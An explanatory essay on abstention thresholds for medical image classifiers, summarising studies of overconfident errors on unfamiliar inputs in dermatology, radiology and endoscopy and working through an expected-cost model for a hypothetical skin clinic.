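*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports on a challenge in which 64 teams built algorithms to recognise eight skin conditions. The test images also showed conditions that were absent from training, mostly scars and harmless inflammation.

On average, the top 25 algorithms labelled 47.1% of these conditions, which they had not been trained on, as cancer: 32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma. Doctors who followed the labels would have performed many unnecessary biopsies. The labels depended heavily on the type of input. The algorithms labelled 44% of scars as basal cell carcinoma, probably because both are pink, and 31% of normal variations in skin colour and similar features as melanoma.

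If the algorithms had labelled the same scars "mole" with the same confidence, few patients would have needed a biopsy. The percentages count every top label, regardless of confidence, so they don't show how many of the errors a confidence threshold would have stopped.

A person can also get a referred case wrong. In a comparison on part of the test set, dermatologists correctly placed 26% of the untrained conditions outside the eight classes, and the algorithms 6%. The dermatologists saw only still images and might do better in a clinic, but the penalty for abstaining, d, still has to include the errors people make. If the time a referral takes adds 0.05 to the penalty and the person is wrong 10% of the time, d is 0.15 and the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.85.

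Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, wanted a classifier to recognise common skin conditions and abstain on rare ones it had never seen. In their data, 26 common conditions made up about 80% of cases, and 199 rare ones the rest. They assigned penalties to both errors and abstentions, and a dermatologist checked the penalties they chose.

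| Case | The classifier answers | The classifier abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Common condition | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | 0.5 |
| Unseen rare condition | 1 | 0 |

Softmax confidence alone separated common from unseen conditions with an AUROC of 72.1%. The best system, which combined five networks trained with examples of other rare conditions, reached 83.0%. Its total penalty was lowest at a threshold that made it abstain on 92% of the unseen conditions.

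That threshold probably wouldn't be the best one in a clinic. Unseen conditions made up 937 of the 2,129 test cases, or 44%, which is more than twice the share of rare conditions in the original data. When unseen conditions are less common, abstaining prevents fewer errors and unnecessarily sends more cases of common conditions to a doctor.

The costs also treat all unseen conditions alike. Dermatologists had rated 64 of the 937 cases as high-risk, meaning that the condition could cause permanent impairment or death without treatment. A wrong label for one of these cases has a cost of 1, the same as a wrong label for a harmless rash. The system was best at separating high-risk conditions from common ones, with an AUROC of 89.2%, compared with 81.4% for medium-risk and 83.3% for low-risk conditions.

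### When no confidence is high enough

The costs that Roy and colleagues use lead to a stricter version of Chow's rule. Let u be the probability that an input is unfamiliar, and q the probability that the top class is right if the input is familiar. Answering costs 1 − (1 − u)q on average, and abstaining costs (1 − u)d, because it is free for unfamiliar inputs. Answering is cheaper when

q > 1/(1 − u) − d.

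| Cost of abstaining, d | Chance that the input is unfamiliar, u | Threshold for q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 2% | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 5% | Above 1 |

In the last row, the system should abstain even if there is no doubt which known class fits best. Softmax confidence is at best an estimate of q, since it divides all the probability among the known classes. A system that receives many unfamiliar inputs therefore needs a separate estimate of u.

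*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a radiology model that identified an artificial X-ray of an apple as a breast prosthesis and remained highly confident when challenged. The report calls the error reasonable, because the two look alike on an X-ray, and concludes that no confidence signal can fully prevent such cases. The developer's own system uses a separate check to reject inputs that it identifies as unfamiliar.

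### Confidence during medical failures

*Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* compares three models that outline tumours in liver scans. On scans from outside the training dataset, two of them had an average confidence of 0.41 to 0.46 when they failed completely. The third, SwinUNETR, averaged 0.977 to 0.981. If scans with confidence below 0.95 were sent to a doctor, the doctor would see a typical failure of the first two models but not of SwinUNETR. The paper argues that anyone choosing a model should give confident errors extra weight, because people are the least likely to catch them.

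A program could also catch some errors, whatever the model's confidence, by comparing each predicted tumour with an outline of the liver. In one of the two test collections, SwinUNETR typically placed 24.5% of its predicted tumour volume outside the liver, compared with 0.3% for the other models.

*A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata* gives a more reassuring example, from the most confident errors of three networks that classify bone X-rays as normal, benign or malignant. When the networks misclassified a malignant lesion, their confidence was never above 0.76, so sending every case below 0.80 to a doctor would have included all of these errors. But the researchers proposed that threshold after seeing the errors. The X-rays were also of familiar kinds, so the result doesn't show how confident the networks would be on unfamiliar inputs.

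A threshold can also help only if it leaves most cases for people to judge. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model for images of the digestive tract detected only 41.7% of disease cases when the source of the images changed. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on diseased and healthy cases, was 0.646. Keeping only the most confident quarter of its answers raised this to 0.798, which is still low for answers that nobody checks.

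When a model states its confidence in words or numbers, a threshold may stop even fewer errors. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites audits of vision-language models on brain scans, in which the average stated confidence on wrong answers was between 0.82 and 0.97.

Another approach is to train a system to decide when to hand a case to a doctor, but such a system may also fail on inputs unlike its training data. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared this approach with uncertainty scores for a classifier that checks eye photographs for glaucoma. They conclude that uncertainty scores "may be a promising choice" for deciding when to defer.

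### Estimating the cost

To combine confidence with frequency and harm, a tester can multiply them:

expected cost = number of inputs × share of this kind × share above the threshold × average cost of an error

*Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* reports that 2,047 of the 8,238 test images in the skin-cancer challenge showed conditions the classifier wasn't trained on. With no confidence threshold, all the answers on those images are accepted, and if the conditions are harmless, 47.1% of the answers, or about 964, are false alarms for cancer. The organisers chose the mix of images, though, and a clinic's would differ. If only 5% of the 8,238 images showed such conditions, there would be about 194 of these false alarms.

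A fuller estimate treats different kinds of unfamiliar input separately. The next table describes a hypothetical skin clinic with 10,000 cases and a threshold of 0.95. The frequencies of the two kinds of rare condition follow from the data Roy and colleagues used, and all other numbers are invented.

| Unfamiliar input | Share of cases | Share above the threshold | Cost per error | Expected cost |
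|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare condition, low or medium risk | 18.6% | 30% | 1 | 558 |
| Rare condition, high risk | 1.4% | 10% | 100 | 1,400 |
| Static from a faulty camera | 0.01% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Static is the most confident failure but does by far the least harm. Removing it would reduce total harm by 1, while halving the share of high-risk conditions that pass the threshold would reduce it by 700. These figures depend on their inputs. If the harm assigned to a high-risk error were 10 instead of 100, the high-risk row would fall to 140 and the low- and medium-risk conditions would matter more.

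Separate rows are necessary because confidence and harm can be related. In this example, 28.6% of the rare conditions pass the threshold, and an error on one causes an average harm of 7.9. Multiplying those averages gives an expected harm of about 4,500, more than twice the correct total of 1,958. The estimate is too high because the dangerous conditions pass the threshold less often than the others.

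The clinic also has to count the cost of sending familiar cases to a doctor. Suppose a higher threshold halves the share of high-risk conditions that pass but sends an additional 1,000 common cases to a doctor, at 0.05 each. The change saves 700 and costs 50, so it is worth adopting. If an error on a high-risk condition cost only 5, the saving would be 35, and the clinic would do better to keep the original threshold unless the higher one also stopped enough of the lower-cost errors.
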